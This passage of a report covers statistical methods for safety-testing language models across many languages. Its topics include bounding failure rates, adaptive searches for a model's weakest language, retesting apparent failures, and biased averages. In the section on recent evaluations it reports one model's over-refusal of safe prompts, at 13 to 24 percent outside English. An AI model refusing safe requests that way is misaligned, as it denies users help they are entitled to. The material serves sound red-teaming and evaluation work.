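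For a speaker-weighted claim, testers should cover all the languages with many users, so they can bound the overall failure rate without assuming anything about the untested languages. If the tested languages account for 95 percent of users and have a weighted failure rate of 2 percent, the overall rate is between 1.9 percent (if the model never fails in the other languages) and 6.9 percent (if it always does). If they accounted for only 70 percent of users, the range would be 1.4 to 31.4 percent.

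Estimating an unweighted mean requires a random sample from the full list of languages, because each small language counts as much as English. Estimating the mean of the worst tenth requires a larger sample, because the worst tenth of 20 languages is only two, and those two may look worst partly by chance.

Chance affects the worst result even more. Sabadin and colleagues simulated tests in which the true error rate was 10 percent in every language. With ten languages and 100 prompts in each, the gap between the best and worst results averaged 9.2 points, so the apparently weakest language would have a measured rate of around 15 percent. With 20 languages, the gap grew to 11.1 points. With ten languages and 400 prompts in each, it was 4.6 points.

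They recommend shuffling the results among the languages many times to see how large a gap chance alone would produce, and publishing the worst language's rate with its own margin of error. A tester needs about 200 prompts per language to have an 80 percent chance of detecting one language that is 10 points worse than the others, and about 800 per language if the difference is 5 points.

A developer can't verify a claim about the weakest of 7,000 languages by running more prompts. Even if 299 randomly sampled languages all passed, about 70 of the 7,000 could still fail. A developer can verify a weakest-language claim only for a list of named languages, by testing every one.

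## Searching for the weakest language

A developer that can't test every language on its list can still search the list for weak ones. The tester then picks languages that look weak, rather than a sample that resembles the rest of the list, because the goal is to find the highest failure rate. That rate can matter more than the average for deliberate misuse and for small language communities.

The worst rate a team finds depends on how it searches as well as on the model. If one team tests a model in 10 languages and another tests it in 60, the second team will probably report a higher worst rate. Readers can't interpret that rate unless they know how many languages the team tried, how it chose them and how many prompts it used in each.

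Searching for the weakest language also requires dividing effort differently than estimating an average does. *Active Bayesian Assessment of Black-Box Classifiers* (Ji, Logan and colleagues, 2020) considers programs that sort inputs into categories. To find the group of inputs in which a program is least accurate, testers should concentrate on groups that could still turn out to be the worst, even if those groups are small.

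### Random, predicted and adaptive search

The simplest search picks languages at random. If 5 of 200 languages are weak and a tester picks 20, the chance of missing all five is

(180/200) × (179/199) × (178/198) × (177/197) × (176/196) = 0.59

Each fraction is the chance that one more weak language is among the 180 that the tester didn't pick. Finding the single weakest language is harder than finding any of the five:

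| Languages tested | Chance of missing all five weak languages | Chance of including the single weakest |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 59% | 10% |
| 40 | 32% | 20% |
| 60 | 16% | 30% |
| 90 | 5% | 45% |

For a very long list, the number of languages needed is about ln(1/δ)/η, where η is the share of weak languages and δ is the acceptable chance of missing them all. If 2.5 percent of languages are weak and the acceptable chance of missing them is 5 percent, about 120 languages are needed. *Asymptotically Optimal Pure Exploration for Infinite-Armed Bandits* (2023) describes an earlier search method that starts by drawing about ln(1/δ)/η candidates.

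A tester can instead rank the languages by a predictor, such as exam accuracy, and start with those that look worst. If each of the five weak languages independently has a 50 percent chance of being among the 20 that look worst, testing those 20 will miss all five 3 percent of the time. But weak languages may share a cause that the predictor doesn't capture, and then the tester would miss them together. Olmo's failure rate in Amharic rose to 23.1 percent after safety training that included Amharic. A ranking based on which languages were in the safety training would have put Amharic near the end of the testing order.

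Results from other models can also help predict a model's weakest languages. In *Beyond Scores and Rankings*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well a small part of a benchmark reveals a model's three weakest languages. They used seven multilingual benchmarks of ability, not safety, with 11 to 21 languages each. Random guessing would identify about 18 percent of the weakest languages. Using a random 10 percent of the questions identified 52 percent, and the best method, which also used other models' answers, identified 64 percent. With only 1 percent of the questions, random selection identified 31 percent, while one method that used other models' answers identified 60 percent.

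Most of that success therefore seems to come from models having similar weak languages. That similarity helps less when a model has an unusual weakness. Someone using results from GPT models to search for Grok's weakest language would probably have started with Swahili or Javanese, but Grok did worst in English.

An adaptive search uses each result to decide what to test next. For example, in the results that Neuwinger and colleagues published for Apertus v1.5, the four highest failure rates were in Yoruba, Hausa, Zulu and Swahili, and the only other sub-Saharan African language tested was Amharic. A tester could draw ten of the 59 languages at random and, after any rate above 8 percent, test the other languages from the same region. This search would find Yoruba, the weakest, whenever the draw included at least one of the four, which happens 53 percent of the time. It would take at most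 14 tests, whereas 14 random tests would include Yoruba only 24 percent of the time. The comparison somewhat favors the adaptive search, since a tester who hadn't seen the results might have grouped the languages by script or family instead.

Thompson sampling is a common rule for adaptive searches. For each language, the tester keeps a range of failure rates that fit the results so far. The tester draws one rate at random from each range and runs the next prompt in the language with the highest draw. A language with few results has a wide range, so it sometimes gets the highest draw and is tested again.

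Suppose a model has given 3 unsafe answers out of 10 in language A and none out of 5 in language B. If the tester started by treating all failure rates as equally likely, B gets the next prompt about 14 percent of the time. If B had 50 safe answers in a row instead of 5, it would get the next prompt less than once in 1,000 draws.

### Exploring and confirming

Testers with a limited budget have to choose between trying more languages and further testing the suspicious ones. Statisticians study this trade-off as best-arm identification, in which a player tries to find the best of several slot machines ("arms"). For safety testers, each language is an arm, and the "best" one has the highest failure rate. *An ε-Best-Arm Identification Algorithm for Fixed-Confidence and Beyond* (2023) distinguishes two versions of the problem. With fixed confidence, the player tries to use as few plays as possible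 to make the chance of a wrong answer small enough. With a fixed budget, the player has a set number of plays and tries to make a wrong answer as unlikely as possible. Testers who have already hired their translators and graders are usually in the fixed-budget case.

Jamieson, Haas and Recht (2016), in *On the Detection of Mixture Distributions*, study a version in which a player has a bag of coins, a small share of which come up heads more often than the rest, and wants to find one of these biased coins in as few flips as possible. A good adaptive player soon puts back coins that look ordinary and keeps flipping those that look biased. If the two kinds of coin are very similar, a player who flips every coin the same number of times can need about 1/α times as many flips as the adaptive player, where α is the share of biased coins. For 5 weak languages out of 200, that would be 40 times as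 many. The gap is smaller when the number of flips per coin is chosen well, and also when the weak languages are much worse than the others.

Testers can get much of the benefit with a two-stage search. Suppose the five weak languages each have a failure rate of 30 percent and the other 195 each have a rate of 2 percent. A tester with 10,000 prompts could run 500 in each of 20 random languages, but would miss all five weak ones 59 percent of the time. The tester could instead run 20 prompts in all 200 languages, then 400 new ones in every language that gave at least three unsafe answers. This would catch each weak language 96 percent of the time, flag only one or two of the others, and take about 6,500 prompts.

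A short first stage is much less likely to find milder weaknesses. A language with a 10 percent failure rate would give three or more unsafe answers out of 20 only 32 percent of the time. Covering 200 languages also adds costs beyond running the prompts, because the tester needs a translation and a fluent grader for each language.

How much testing a language needs also depends on what the tester wants to show. Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier (2018), in *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean*, studied how to decide whether the lowest of several averages is below a limit. Deciding whether the highest failure rate is above a limit is the same problem in reverse. For a 5 percent chance of error, their results imply that a language with failure rate p needs on average at least this many prompts to show which side of the limit L it is on:

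minimum prompts = 2.65 ÷ [ p × ln(p/L) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − L)) ]

With a limit of 10 percent, this gives:

- About 4 prompts to show that a language with a failure rate of 60 percent is above the limit.
- About 52 prompts per language, or over 10,000 in total, to show that 200 languages with a rate of 2 percent are all below it.
- About 1,100 prompts for a language with a rate of 8 percent, because it is so close to the limit.

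Refuting a claim about the weakest language can therefore take far fewer prompts than confirming one, though the figure of 4 doesn't include the work of finding the right language.

Kaufmann and colleagues show that Thompson sampling works well if some language is above the limit, because it soon runs nearly all its tests on the worst one. If no language is above the limit, it tests the others too little to show that they are below it. Kaufmann and colleagues propose a variation called Murphy sampling, after Murphy's law. It draws a plausible failure rate for each language, with at least one above the limit, then tests the language with the highest rate. They prove that in the long run this divides the tests optimally whether or not a language is above the limit.

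### When the worst result is due to chance

A search that covers many languages will find some that look weak by chance. Suppose 60 languages all have a true failure rate of 5 percent and each is tested with 100 prompts. Each language then has a 2.8 percent chance of giving 10 or more unsafe answers, and there is an 82 percent chance that at least one of the 60 will. The highest observed rate will average 10.6 percent, about twice the true rate. With only ten languages, it would average 8.6 percent.

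The tester therefore has to retest the apparently weakest language on new prompts. If its true failure rate is 5 percent, another 100 prompts will give 5 percent on average and reach 10 percent again only 2.8 percent of the time. The tester should estimate the failure rate from the retest alone. Averaging a first result of 10 percent with a retest result of 5 percent would give 7.5 percent, which is still too high because the tester picked the language for its high first result.

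The prompts have to be new because some of the old ones may be faulty. If a mistranslation caused several of the failures, running the same prompts again would reproduce them. A fluent speaker should also check the translations and the judge's labels before anyone reports the language as weak.

Even a careful retest estimates only the failure rate of the language that the search found. If another language on the list is weaker, the true maximum failure rate is higher. Kaufmann and colleagues note that there is no unbiased estimator of the most extreme of several averages.

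The tester may then want to know the cause. The Frontier Model Forum advises testing the model separately from the finished product, since the fault could be in the model, the filters around it, or both. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that, across 50 languages, R1 got 85.9 percent of the possible safety points with the company's risk control system and 74.2 percent without it.

### Adaptive designs in recent evaluations

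Recent multilingual safety tests often fix the number of prompts in advance. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) used the same prompts in all 12 of its languages, including 100 from StrongREJECT. This makes the languages easy to compare, but uses as many prompts on languages that look safe as on those that look weak. One of the two models it tested refused unsafe prompts about equally often across languages, but its rate of over-refusal (refusing safe prompts) was 6.4 percent in English and between 13.0 and 23.7 percent in the other languages. An adaptive search that counted only unsafe answers could have missed the over-refusal.

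Researchers have tried adaptive designs on other kinds of test. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) compared several rules for choosing which scenario to run next when testing an AI agent that handles airline bookings. They replayed 824 recorded runs of 70 scenarios as if each rule had made the choices. They weighted failures by seriousness, so a failed payment counted for more than a failed lookup. The table shows the percentage of the highest possible weighted total that each rule found.

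| Rule for choosing the next scenario | After 50 runs | After 300 runs | After 700 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9 | 36.5 | 82.4 |
| Equal runs for all | 24.9 | 37.0 | 81.2 |
| Highest failure rate so far | 66.5 | 70.4 | 99.9 |
| Failure rate so far × seriousness | 82.1 | 82.5 | 99.9 |
| Thompson sampling × seriousness | 81.8 | 90.3 | 99.7 |
| The same, with a predictor | 86.1 | 90.1 | 99.7 |

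Adaptive rules helped most when the budget was small. The predictor, which used features such as whether the task involved a payment, made a clear difference only up to 100 runs. After that, the scenarios' own results were informative enough without it.

These gains may not carry over fully to languages. The total counts every failure, so a rule could score well by running the same bad scenario repeatedly. Someone looking for weak languages gains little from a hundredth failure in a language already known to be weak. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury also acknowledge that finding more failures doesn't necessarily mean finding more kinds of failure.

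Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, estimated how many prompts in a benchmark a model handles reliably. They chose which prompt to test next by how much the result would reduce the uncertainty in that estimate. On two benchmarks for agents, this took 43 to 44 percent fewer answers than testing every prompt equally. On a set of 100 harmful prompts, it saved almost nothing when "reliably" meant refusing more than 95 percent of the time, because the model refused nearly all the prompts at about that rate and each of those needed many tests. With a threshold of 80 percent or lower, the method saved 54 to 84 percent. An adaptive search across languages would probably also save little if most failure rates were close to the limit.

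Other designs explicitly divide the testing budget between exploring and confirming. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) starts with a few answers per prompt, then does more testing on the prompts that haven't failed yet but are most likely to. *ProbeLLM* (2026) searches neglected areas and also tries variations on known failures. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026), which looks for unsupported answers from meeting assistants, found 2.5 times as many failures as random testing.

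*FailureScope* (2026) gives each group of tasks a minimum number of tests before distributing the rest, and treats three per group as enough for a reliable failure rate. Three prompts per language would be too few. If a language had a failure rate of 60 percent, three prompts would produce at least one unsafe answer 94 percent of the time, but at a rate of 10 percent they would do so only 27 percent of the time.

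### Why the results can't simply be averaged

An adaptive search runs more prompts in weak languages, so pooling all its answers overstates the average failure rate. In the two-stage example, the true average over the 200 languages is 2.7 percent, but about 11 percent of the answers in the search would be unsafe, because nearly a third of the prompts went to the five weak languages.

Averaging the separate rates for each language can err in the other direction, making the overall failure rate too low. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that averages from adaptive tests are systematically too low under certain natural conditions, for example when promising treatments in a clinical trial get more patients. Similarly, a search for weak languages gives more prompts to languages with high failure rates. A language that looks weak by chance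 gets more prompts, which correct the error, while one that looks safe by chance gets no more, so its estimated failure rate stays too low.

For example, suppose a language has a true failure rate of 10 percent and the tester starts with ten prompts. If all ten answers are safe, which happens 35 percent of the time, the tester stops and records a rate of zero. Otherwise the tester runs 90 more prompts and records the rate over all 100. The recorded rate averages 6.9 percent.

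The simplest remedy is to keep a random subsample separate from the search:

1. Before the search starts, draw some languages at random from the full list, say 20 of the 200, and fix the number of prompts for each.
2. Run all of those prompts, even if the early results look uninteresting.
3. Calculate averages and prediction intervals from those results only.
4. Let the search use the same results to decide where to look next, but keep any extra prompts it runs in these languages out of the averages.

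The random subsample also checks the predictor. If testing shows that a language in the subsample is weak, but the predictor ranked it among the safest, the tester knows not to trust the ranking. A tester who tried only the languages ranked weakest would never discover this mistake.

Testers who compare two models face a similar problem, because separate adaptive searches will test the models on different things. Kher and colleagues instead choose each prompt for how much it helps the comparison and give it to both models. In a simulation with a small budget, this method identified the better model 84 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for equal testing.

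### What a failed search supports

A search that finds no weak language is evidence that there are none, but its strength depends on how likely the search was to find one if any existed. For example, a tester might initially think it equally likely that a list of 200 languages has five weak ones or none. The tester then searches 20 of the languages, with enough prompts to recognize any weak one, and finds none.

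| How the tester chose the 20 languages | Chance of missing all five | Remaining probability that the list has five weak ones |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 59% | 37% |
| Predictor with a 30% chance of picking each weak language | 17% | 14% |
| Predictor with a 50% chance of picking each weak language | 3% | 3% |
| Predictor that ranks all the weak languages too low | 100% | 50% |

The middle two rows assume that the predictor catches or misses each weak language independently. If the languages are weak for the same reason, the chance of missing all five is higher. A tester who doesn't know how good the predictor is can't tell which row applies. A random search that finds no weak languages gives an upper bound on their share without a predictor.

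The number of prompts per language determines how large a weakness must be for the tester to detect it. If each language produces fewer than three unsafe answers to 20 prompts, a failure rate of 30 percent is unlikely in any particular tested language, but 10 percent is quite possible. A search that finds no weak language also provides no direct evidence about languages or scripts that weren't on the candidate list.

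*DeepSeek-R1* labels a language high-risk if a model scores below 60 in it, and concludes that R1 has no obvious language-specific vulnerabilities. The test had 9,330 questions in 50 languages, or about 187 per language. The result is good evidence against a severe weakness in those 50 languages. But a language with a score of 61 would not be labeled high-risk, even though that is 13 points below R1's overall score without the risk control system.

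Adaptive searches can leave some languages on the list almost untested. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a scenario with few runs and no failures has not been verified as safe, because most of the runs went to other scenarios. A tester who reports a failed search should therefore publish the number of prompts tested in each language on the list, even if that number is zero.
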